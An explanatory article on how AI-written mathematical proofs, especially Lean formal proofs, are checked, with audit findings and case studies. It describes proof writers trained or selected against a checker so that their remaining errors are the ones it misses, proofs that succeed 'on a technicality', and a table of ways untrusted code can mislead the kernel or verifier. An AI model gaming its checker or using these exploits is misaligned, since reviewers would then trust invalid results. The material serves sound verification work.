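# Checking mathematical proofs and reasoning written by AI systems

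## What checking an AI-written proof involves

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a theorem from accepted assumptions by valid steps. AI systems now write proofs, some of them nearly two hundred pages long and on problems that had been open for decades. Checking such a proof means finding out whether the argument is valid and whether it proves the intended theorem. Here, the *proof writer* is the AI system that produced the argument, and the *checker* is the program, language model, person or combination of these that accepts or rejects it.

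### Prose proofs and formal proofs

Mathematicians mostly write *prose proofs*, which use ordinary mathematical language, as in a journal paper. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) illustrates the stages of checking with a small example, the inequality between the geometric and the arithmetic mean, which says that √(xy) ≤ (x + y)/2 for non-negative real numbers x and y. The prose proof takes one line. A square is never negative, so 0 ≤ (√x − √y)² = x − 2√(xy) + y, and moving the middle term to the other side and dividing by two gives the inequality.

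A competent reader at once accepts a line that replaces √x·√y with √(xy), filling in the unstated condition that x and y are not negative. Prose proofs are full of such gaps, and they work because a doubtful reader can ask for more detail. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman borrows an account of this from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in which a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who withholds belief until the argument compels it.

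A *formal proof* leaves no gaps. Its author writes it in a logical language so exact that a program can check every step. Here is the same theorem in Lean, the *proof assistant* (software for writing and checking formal proofs) that mathematicians use most:

```
theorem am_gm (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    Real.sqrt (x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (Real.sqrt x - Real.sqrt y) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg _
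  rw [Real.sqrt_mul hx y]
  nlinarith [Real.sq_sqrt hx, Real.sq_sqrt hy]
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. It introduces two real numbers, assumes that neither is negative (assumptions `hx` and `hy`), and states the inequality. The remaining lines are the proof. The first uses the library fact `sq_nonneg` to show that the square is at least zero. The second rewrites √(xy) as √x·√y, which requires `hx`, an assumption the prose version used without comment. The last line calls a search procedure, `nlinarith`, which works out the remaining algebra automatically.

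A procedure like `nlinarith` is a complicated program and may well contain mistakes, so Lean does not rely on it. The procedure has to output a complete derivation in elementary logical steps, which a small core program, the *kernel*, then checks. If a fault in the procedure makes the derivation invalid, the kernel rejects it, so users only have to trust a small amount of software. The same kernel has checked the library facts. Most of them come from Mathlib, Lean's human-reviewed library, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

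The guarantee is strong but narrow. Mickus and Petkevičius stress that the kernel certifies that the code proves the statement as written in the code, and cannot check whether that statement matches what anybody meant. If `0 ≤ x` in the example is changed to `1 ≤ x`, Lean will still accept a proof, although the theorem no longer covers x = ½. A file that compiles also may not contain a proof, because Lean allows the placeholder `sorry` to stand in for a missing argument.

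Formal proofs were rare until recently because they took so much work to write. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work and had about 500,000 lines. *Autoformalisation*, in which AI translates prose mathematics into a formal language, has reduced that work. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its system had generated a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

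### What an acceptance is worth

A checker can accept a wrong proof (a *false acceptance*) or reject a correct one (a *false rejection*). The probability that an accepted proof is correct depends on the rates of both errors and on the proportion of submitted proofs that are correct.

When most submitted proofs are wrong, many of the proofs a checker accepts can be wrong too, even if it rejects nearly all the wrong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of submitted proofs are correct, and that the checker passes 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, 100 are correct, and the checker passes 90 of them. The other 900 are wrong, and it passes 45 of them. It therefore accepts 135 proofs, of which 90, or about 67%, are correct.

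Changing one number at a time shows where the trouble comes from:

| Submitted proofs that are correct | Correct proofs passed | Wrong proofs passed | Chance that an accepted proof is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 100% | 5% | 69% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |

Cutting false acceptances by a factor of ten helps a great deal, while eliminating false rejections barely helps. The main attraction of a formal check is therefore its false acceptance rate, which is close to zero if we consider only whether the code proves the formal statement and leave aside bugs in the checking software. The last row matters most for famous open problems, where few attempted proofs are correct.

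This calculation is often easier in odds. Before the check, the odds that a proof is correct are 1 to 9. A pass multiplies them by 90/5 = 18, which gives 2 to 1. A pass from a second checker with the same error rates would multiply them by 18 again, to 36 to 1, or about 97%, if its errors are independent of the first checker's. If the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, the odds stay at 2 to 1 however many times it runs.

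### Why the source of the proof matters

The calculation treats the checker's 5% false acceptance rate as fixed. That is roughly fair for an honest but fallible student, whose mistakes come from haste or misunderstanding and are not particularly related to what the examiner tends to overlook. An error rate measured on last year's students is therefore a reasonable guide to this year's. But when a proof writer has been selected or trained for approval, its remaining errors are the ones the checker misses. Suppose the checker catches 95 of every 100 wrong drafts. If the proof writer can try drafts against the checker and submit only those that pass, the only wrong drafts it submits are the other five. The same checker will then pass every wrong submission, so its false acceptance rate rises from 5% to 100% even though the checker hasn't changed, and the second pass adds no information.

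*Reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely, can build the same effect into the system itself. If the reward is the checker's approval, training strengthens whatever led to approval, whether the proof was correct or the checker missed an error. This can happen without any intention to deceive. A checker's error rate on ordinary mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to how well it checks proofs from a system trained against it or a similar checker.

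### The scale of the task

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

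Reading the results takes far longer. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the most prominent problems in the release, found manuscripts of 170 to 200 pages. None had gone through peer review, and OpenAI's catalogue of the formal proofs listed their review status as "unchecked". One topology paper relies on about 1,700 lines of hand calculation and comes with no code. Some papers also depend on others. The proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions uses two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would invalidate the proof.

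Published counts of the release differ, mostly because they count different things. The figure of 722 is the number of manuscripts at first publication. These fall into 372 families, each about one problem, and a family can contain several closely related papers (one has nine). The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports "more than 350" findings, evidently a rounded count of families. The origin of another circulating figure, 377 results, is less clear. It may be based on family labels, which go above 372 (Xie describes a family numbered 376).

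The 372 problems came from about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 (roughly 234) as fully solved and another 27% (roughly 100) as solved in special cases. The success rate of about 9% (372 of 4,000) is close to the 10% in the worked calculation, but it is a different quantity. Many of the other attempts may have produced no finished proof, and the published papers are those left after whatever selection OpenAI applied.

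The published Lean figures are not directly comparable. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's own count of 300 headline results formalised out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. The total of 719 matches the 722 papers less three that OpenAI had by then withdrawn. A month later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with *some* Lean code. That is a looser test than having the headline result formalised, and OpenAI had also promised to keep adding code. Buzzard also reported that 290 theorems have Lean code, although for around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252, which may be lower than OpenAI's 300 only because several manuscripts can present the same theorem.

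By any of these counts, more than half of the papers had no formal proof, and OpenAI warned that some of those results could have issues. The rest had formal proofs, but the work of interpreting them was unfinished. Buzzard wrote in mid-November that for many of the papers, people had not yet run the tests that AI-generated Lean code needs, though he said he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

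Where formal code exists, it can greatly reduce how much a person has to read. One of the longest papers in the release proves, over 199 pages, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. Someone who trusts the kernel to check the proof can study those nine lines and the definitions behind them instead of reading the 199 pages.

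### The order of the checks

This is also why someone checking a new AI-written proof would start with the statement. The steps below are in a sensible order, and the later ones matter most when there is no formal proof.

1. Compare the formal statement, with every definition it relies on, against the theorem that the paper announces.
2. Compile the code on an isolated machine and have the kernel check it, using a tool such as Comparator, which tests an untrusted Lean proof against a trusted file containing the statement.
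3. Give any part that exists only in prose to a *language-model grader*, a language model asked to find errors or assign a score, because this is cheap enough to do for every page.
4. Ask an expert in the field to referee the prose proof, concentrating on the steps that carry the argument and on the earlier results it cites.
5. Have another person or AI system prove the same theorem without sight of the first proof, which is called *independent re-derivation*.
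6. Try to refute the result by looking for a counterexample to the theorem, or to one of the intermediate claims on which it depends.

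## Making sure the formal statement is the intended theorem

A formal proof can be valid in every step and still prove the wrong theorem. On his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a short example, a Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. With the names changed, it amounts to this:

```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

In words, the formal statement is that for all natural numbers x, y, z and k with k at least 3, xᵏ + yᵏ is different from zᵏ. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Taking x = y = z = 0 and k = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed. Requiring x, y and z to be nonzero fixes it.

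This mistake does little damage, because nobody can prove a false statement and repeated failure eventually leads someone to recheck the definition. A statement that is weaker than intended is worse, because it can be proved without proving the intended theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) catalogues such errors in five collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. One problem is to prove an inequality and find the cases in which its two sides are equal, but the Lean version contains only the inequality. The paper also mentions problem 480 on the website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Its formal version required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

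Other errors come from Lean's conventions. A Lean function normally has to return a value for every input of its type, so the library supplies default values where ordinary mathematics has none. Dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and in the natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0. A formula can therefore look right but mean something else. For instance, on natural numbers the condition a − b = 0 holds whenever a is at most b, not only when they are equal.

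### How much there is to read

When Mathlib already has every concept in a theorem, a Lean expert can usually compare the formal statement with the original without much trouble. The comparison takes more work when concepts are missing. Buzzard gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem about the geometry of spaces defined by polynomial equations. Someone has proposed a formal statement of it for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's open collection of unsolved problems written in Lean. Just stating the conjecture this way takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

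The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case, except that the company Axiom has announced a formal proof. The theorem lists all the finite groups that serve as building blocks for the others. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups that don't belong to any infinite family. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully. He writes that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

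A valid proof of the classification of finite simple groups is evidence that the definitions in its statement are correct, but it rules out only some errors. The theorem usually states that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition replaced a sporadic group with some other group, the real one would be missing, so the statement would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if a definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would only become weaker, and the proof would still go through.

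The reader can at least skip the other lines, about 245,000 of them. Mickus and Petkevičius argue that an auditor needs to examine only the statement and the definitions, notation and automatic conversions between types of number that it relies on. An odd supporting lemma, such as their example log(x/x) = 0, can't make a faithful theorem false, because the kernel has checked the whole proof.

### Code that proves some other result

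Sometimes the code never states the intended theorem. Buzzard found this for around 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code. One of them is Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. OpenAI's paper announces a proof with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic, but the headline theorem in the accompanying Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this corollary an impressive achievement in itself, but it is not the conjecture, and OpenAI never claimed it was. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some formalisations were complete.

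Mickus and Petkevičius found a milder form of the problem on Prove2Me, a platform where people and AI systems formalise mathematics together. They audited a project on multiplying large integers faster than the best known methods. The platform marked five of the project's ten parts as proved, but only three of those were proved in full. The other two were proved only for special cases with fixed constants. In a separate session, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none of them settled any part of the target problem, so a count of verified theorems would have overstated the session's progress.

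### When the written problem is at fault

A faithful translation also preserves any mistake in the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a benchmark problem whose English text swaps two variables in the solution of an equation, so no faithful Lean translation could be true.

An error in a problem's statement can make it easier to prove, as happened with Erdős problem 124. Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved this easier version in Lean. In the Lean community's discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Buzzard asked that someone who knew the problem first confirm the statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, had already done much of this work. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom worked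 out the most sensible version of the question where Erdős had been ambiguous.

A much more prominent case followed in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof, with Lean code, that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that the flow can become infinitely fast at some point. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether this can happen. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that option "C" in the institute's official problem statement permits an external force on the fluid, and that OpenAI's proof depends on a highly contrived one. Most specialists had been thinking of a fluid with no such force. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's blow-up disappears without the force. The proof therefore satisfies the official wording but leaves open the question most experts cared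 about, and comparing the Lean code with the official statement could not have revealed this.

### Checking a statement

The simplest safeguard is to have someone other than the proof writer write the formal statement. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in February 2026 that subtle errors in a formal statement can allow a proof "on a technicality", especially when an AI system wrote the statement too. Boris Alexeev used the AI system Aristotle for most of a formalisation of Erdős problem 367 but, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, wrote the final statement by hand for this reason.

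Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, gives the AI system under test a finished formal statement of each problem. The system cannot change the statement, because Comparator rejects any submission that proves a different one. Fifty of the statements come from Formal Conjectures. Epoch AI produced the rest by autoformalisation, and Bloom compared each of those with the original problem.

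This arrangement suits well-known conjectures because someone can prepare the statement in advance. But an ordinary preprint usually comes with its own new definitions and its own Lean file. In Rute's (2025) Lean forum thread, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Timothy Chow called this case considerably harder. He wrote that even with an honest and cooperative author, the average referee will struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem is the same as the one in the preprint.

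Whoever wrote the formal statement, a person then has to compare it, and every definition that does not come from Mathlib, with the prose. That means checking the range of each variable, each hypothesis, the order of "for all" and "there exists", and every part of the conclusion. If Lean's `autoImplicit` setting is on, Lean can treat a mistyped name as a new, unrestricted variable, and the file still compiles. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching the setting off, so that the typo causes an immediate error.

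Trying to prove known facts from a definition can expose mistakes that are easy to miss when reading it. Someone might define a prime as a natural number with no divisors except 1 and itself, which sounds right but makes 1 a prime. Trying to prove in Lean that 1 is not prime exposes the mistake. The same method works on harder definitions. For example, a formal definition of the smallest sporadic group should allow a proof that the group has 7,920 elements. Facts like these can't guarantee that a definition is correct, but a wrong definition goes undetected only if it satisfies all of them. In Rute's thread, Joseph Myers pointed out that it may take far fewer such facts to establish what a definition means than to make it convenient for serious proofs.

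### A theorem with impossible hypotheses

A theorem is *vacuous* if its hypotheses can never all hold. It is then true whatever its conclusion, since it makes no claim about any actual case. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in an earlier version of the benchmark CombiBench, and the same mistake fits into a few lines:

```
def HasPeriod (w : ℕ → ℕ) (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i, w (i + p) = w i

theorem least_period_is_seven (w : ℕ → ℕ) (N : ℕ) (hN : 0 < N)
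    (hper : HasPeriod w N)
    (hmin : ∀ p < N, ¬ HasPeriod w p) :
    N = 7 :=
  (hmin 0 hN (fun i => rfl)).elim
```

In the definition, a sequence w has period p if moving p places along never changes the value. In the theorem, N is a positive period of w, and `hmin` is meant to make it the smallest one by ruling out every smaller period. The conclusion that N is 7 is absurd, since the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has smallest period 2.

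The proof works because `hmin` also rules out the period 0. Moving zero places along changes nothing, so every sequence has period 0, and `hmin` is false whenever N is positive. The last line derives this contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. Restricting `hmin` to periods greater than 0 repairs the statement, and the alternating sequence then shows that the repaired statement is false.

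A checker can test whether the hypotheses contradict each other by replacing the conclusion with `False` and searching for a proof. If the search succeeds, they do, but if it fails, the contradiction may just be hard to find. An example that satisfies every hypothesis is better, because it proves that they are consistent. Here the alternating sequence with N = 2 satisfies all the repaired hypotheses.

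### Negations and second translations

Trying to prove the negation of a statement catches the opposite kind of error, a statement that is accidentally false. For Buzzard's version of Fermat one line is enough:

```
example : ¬ FermatClaim :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The line substitutes the values 0, 0, 0 and 3, and Lean does the arithmetic. Epoch AI builds this test into its benchmark by accepting disproofs as well as proofs, so a conjecture mistranslated into a false statement might well show up as a surprisingly easy disproof. The test is best tried before there is a proof. Once the kernel has accepted a proof of a statement, its negation can't be proved unless Lean itself is at fault, so failing to prove it gives no further information. The test for contradictory hypotheses is still useful afterwards, because a vacuous theorem has a valid proof.

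Another check is to have two people formalise the theorem separately and then prove in Lean that each version implies the other. For an open problem, this is strong evidence that the versions mean the same thing, because nobody can prove either one alone and so the proof of equivalence has to connect them. The check can be worthless if the theorem already has a proof, because a prover can establish each implication by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean, since Mathlib proves both. As provers improve, they can prove more unrelated statements equivalent in this way.

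Li and colleagues therefore restrict the steps that may lead from one statement to the other. A proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite terms using equations or equivalences from the library, change variables or weaken the statement (by dropping part of a conclusion, for instance), and there must be a chain of such steps in each direction. A program checks that the finished proof uses only these steps. They tested an automatic search for such proofs on 1,303 pairs of statements. It accepted 242 pairs, all of them equivalent, and missed 127, so it found about 66% of the equivalent pairs. That figure uses labels the researchers had corrected themselves. With the published labels, it is 51%.

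The restriction matters more when a language model writes the equivalence proofs. With two of the four prompts that Li and colleagues tried, the model proved both directions for about two in five of the pairs that were not equivalent. Their audit program rejected all 104 such pairs and accepted up to 330 of the 407 equivalent ones. The program rejects a pair whenever it finds no acceptable chain, so it can reject statements that are equivalent. Its acceptance doesn't help if both versions contain the same mistake, which may well happen when two language models read an ambiguous sentence.

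### What audits have found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of their five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems including many duplicates. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical certificate of a fault. Neither number is an error rate, because most warnings point to a possible hazard, such as a division with no condition to exclude zero, and half of the certified faults (199) were unproved axioms in a single benchmark. Another 79 were statements with counterexamples. The researchers also corrected 20 statements with certified faults and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two.

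An audit of published proofs by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, separates the validity of a proof from the fidelity of its statement. Their program runs four checks on each proof:

- It asks the kernel which axioms the proof depends on.
- It searches the code for forbidden proof commands.
- It looks for a counterexample by testing the negation of the statement.
- It scores how closely the formal statement matches the problem in English.

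They applied it to everything the developers of three AI provers had released for the competition benchmark miniF2F. Two of the releases contained proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. All 635 passed the kernel-level audit, with no `sorry` and no unexpected axioms. Eleven of the Kimina proofs failed a stricter standard that does not allow proofs to rely on Lean's compiler. The third release, from Goedel-Prover-V2, contained only the benchmark's statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.

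The matching score, by contrast, marked 15.2% of the statements in DeepSeek's proofs for the test half of miniF2F as misaligned with the English problem. The score comes from a language model that measures how similar texts are in meaning. This is a crude method for mathematics, where one missing condition can change the theorem. In another study, ReForm, human experts found a misalignment rate within 1.2 percentage points of that figure, which supports the overall rate but doesn't show that the program flagged the right problems. DeepSeek's system didn't cause the mismatches, since the statements came with the benchmark.

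Language models can compare statements more directly, with mixed results. On 92 problems chosen because their errors were already known, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models make different kinds of errors. Mickus and Petkevičius cite results from *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), a study of matching papers to Lean code. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that the code captured a result, it was wrong 17.9% of the time, because the formal version was weaker. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes but recognised only 52.4% of the results that the code did capture. Models like these can help decide what a person should read first, but none of them could replace human review.

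Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean suggests that serious errors can go unnoticed when AI systems do most of the checking. In spring 2026 the company announced a library of 45,000 verified Lean declarations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined parts of it. Meta had counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that in the algebraic geometry folder, the parts that worked were exactly those already in Mathlib. These are forum comments on parts of the library, not a systematic count. Still, Meta had tested its translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems, and had not caught these errors.

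### Whether a Lean proof vouches for the prose beside it

Even when the formal statement matches the theorem, the Lean code may not confirm the *argument* in the accompanying paper. Bastounis and colleagues show this with a small example. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong and would be negative at x = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem, but the argument the user wanted to check was wrong.

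When an AI system translates a prose proof into Lean, the Lean proof is likely to differ from the prose. The system usually drafts the Lean proof with the prose as a guide and revises it until it compiles, and nothing in this process rewards staying close to the original. If the prose contains an error, the system can only get the Lean proof to compile by departing from the prose.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar departures in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. One concerns Lemma 8.6, which solves Nφ = F, where F is a smooth function on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined) and N takes the derivative in a fixed direction. ‖F‖ᵣ is the largest size that F and its derivatives up to order r attain. The paper states that ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄, so controlling m derivatives of the solution takes m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker.

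The extra derivative comes from summing a Fourier series differently. The series writes F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. Solving the equation can enlarge each wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives contributes m more such factors. If F has m + 4 derivatives, the terms still shrink like (1 + |k|)⁻³, which is fast enough for a sum over two dimensions to converge. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like (1 + |k|)⁻⁴, so it needs one more derivative.

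A second mismatch is in equation (10.19), a bound on a pressure term that OpenAI uses to show that two solutions are identical. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The bound in the Lean code also depends on the gradient of that difference, and it comes from a different chain of inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code cannot show that OpenAI's prose is right, and that the prose needs ordinary peer review. They do not claim that the prose is wrong. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) notes, in discussing their example, that comparing two arguments is harder than comparing two statements because it requires matching the structure of the proofs as well as what they establish.

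Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate all mathematical prose faithfully. They start by listing all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in a fixed number of variables (at least ten). For the eth polynomial, p, let nₑ be the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, and let rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1). They then imagine a textbook containing the remark that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark only makes sense if nₑ exists, and for some polynomials it doesn't, because the equation has a solution for every n.

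Deciding whether nₑ exists is extremely hard. By a classical theorem, polynomial equations can encode computer programs, so that the equation for a given n has a solution exactly when a certain program halts on input n. Then nₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. No algorithm can decide this for every program, even with an oracle for the halting problem, which reveals whether a given program halts on a given input. More elaborate versions of the construction are harder still, with no upper limit.

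A translation can compile without stating the intended theorem. In Lean, the natural way to write "the smallest n such that" returns 0 when there is no such n. For example, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and nₑ does not exist. Lean still sets nₑ to 0, which makes rₑ equal to 1, and accepts the identity.

The theorem applies to a translator that must give a verdict on every text in the family and must refuse to translate whenever a definition refers to nothing. It would also apply to a human translator who followed any fixed procedure under those requirements, but not to a system that could answer "don't know" or add the existence of nₑ as an explicit hypothesis for someone else to prove. A referee's task is also narrower, since there is only one paper to check and its author should have shown that the objects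 in it exist. The theorem rules out a perfect general-purpose translator but doesn't estimate how often real translations go wrong, for which the Meta library is better evidence.

None of these objections affects the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem to be correct, and Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians became confident in the result because of the Lean check. Mickus and Petkevičius's argument about odd lemmas also applies here. If the final statement is faithful and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds regardless of the intermediate steps. Those steps still matter to anyone who wants to reuse one. A mathematician who cites Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives is relying on OpenAI's prose alone, because the closest formal version supports the estimate only with m + 5.

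## Running a formal check on proof code nobody trusts

Once someone has settled the formal statement, the rest of the check is mechanical, but it takes more than compiling the code. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are intended to mislead the user or exploit faults in the software. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

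This procedure is a precaution. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. But a person checking a proof can't know in advance whether its writer behaved well, so the procedure has to work even if the writer didn't. An older release of The Lean Language Reference recommended its strictest procedure only for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes. The current release recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious.

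The largest public test of the procedure so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof came as Lean code with a four-page note. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 modules, each of which is one Lean file. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, started checking the proof the same day and kept a public log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

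### Compiling in a sandbox

Lean runs programs when it compiles a file. These include proof procedures such as `nlinarith` and any new ones that the file defines and uses. They can do whatever the user's account can do, including deleting files. If hostile code takes over the machine at this stage, no later check on that machine can be trusted.

The first step is therefore to compile the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files a program can change and whether it can reach the network. Buzzard reports on Xena that he did this with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because nobody knows what AI-generated code will do.

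Successful compilation means that Lean could interpret every line and that no proof procedure stopped with an error. Normally it also means that the kernel accepted each theorem. Sutherland's compilation of the Riemann proof finished without errors at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. A later build ran in a sandbox cut off from the network and the rest of the machine. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that this build exported a proof identical to the first build's, which closed a gap people had noticed on the first day.

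The imported library also has to be genuine. An altered copy of Mathlib could define the zeta function differently under the same name, which would change the meaning of any theorem about it. Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files, and 378 from the packages that Mathlib uses, with the official copies, and they matched byte for byte.

### Why "it compiles" is weak evidence

A Lean file can change how Lean reads the code that follows. Mathematicians rely on this because it lets Mathlib offer familiar notation for sums and integrals, but it also means a theorem may not state what it appears to.

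Suppose a file redefines the symbol ≤ for natural numbers so that a ≤ b is true for every a and b. Later theorems that use the symbol look ordinary and compile without a warning. The kernel accepts their proofs, which are valid under the new meaning of ≤. Someone who reads only the final theorem won't notice, because the redefinition could be in any imported file.

Code can also get around the kernel. Rute and Böving (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, discuss the known kinds of exploit and which checks stop them. The main ones are these:

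| What the code might do | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Change notation or keywords so that the statement misleads | Comparing the statement, as the kernel represents it, with a trusted version |
| Leave a step unfinished in an earlier theorem | Listing the axioms behind the final theorem |
| Record a theorem without sending its proof to the kernel | Replaying every proof through the kernel |
| Crash Lean so that it reports no error and never records the theorem | Looking for the theorem in the compiled output |
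| Make Lean's own list of axioms come out wrong | Listing the axioms again from exported data |
| Tamper with the checking program or the machine | Sandboxing, and checking exported data in a separate process |

None of these needs a fault in the kernel, so making the kernel more reliable would not stop them.

### Unfinished steps and extra axioms

Lean treats the placeholder `sorry` as an *axiom*, a statement that it accepts without proof. A theorem can depend on one even if its own proof looks complete:

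```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry

theorem conclusion : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper

#print axioms conclusion
-- 'conclusion' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The proof of `conclusion` does not contain the word `sorry`, and an editor marks the theorem as proved with a blue double tick. But the command on the last line traces everything the proof depends on and reports `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands for an unfinished step.

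A complete proof normally depends on at most three axioms, all standard in Lean:

- `propext` says that two statements that imply each other are equal, so a proof can replace one with the other. An example is "n is even" and "n + 1 is odd".
- `Quot.sound` is for building new objects by treating related ones as the same. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) are different pairs of integers, but they represent the same fraction, and this axiom makes the two fractions equal.
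- `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that is known to have one, without saying which. Together with the other two, it gives the rule that every statement is either true or false.

Ordinary mathematics uses all three axioms freely, so relying on them is no reason to doubt a theorem. Any other axiom is an extra assumption, and in the worst case it could be the theorem itself.

A proof can have a legitimate reason to add an axiom when it needs a long calculation, such as testing whether a large number is prime, because the kernel can be slow at this. *Native evaluation* runs the calculation as compiled code and adds the answer as an axiom. Anyone who accepts the proof then has to trust Lean's compiler and every place where a library substitutes faster code for a definition. External checkers can't repeat the calculation because they don't have the compiler.

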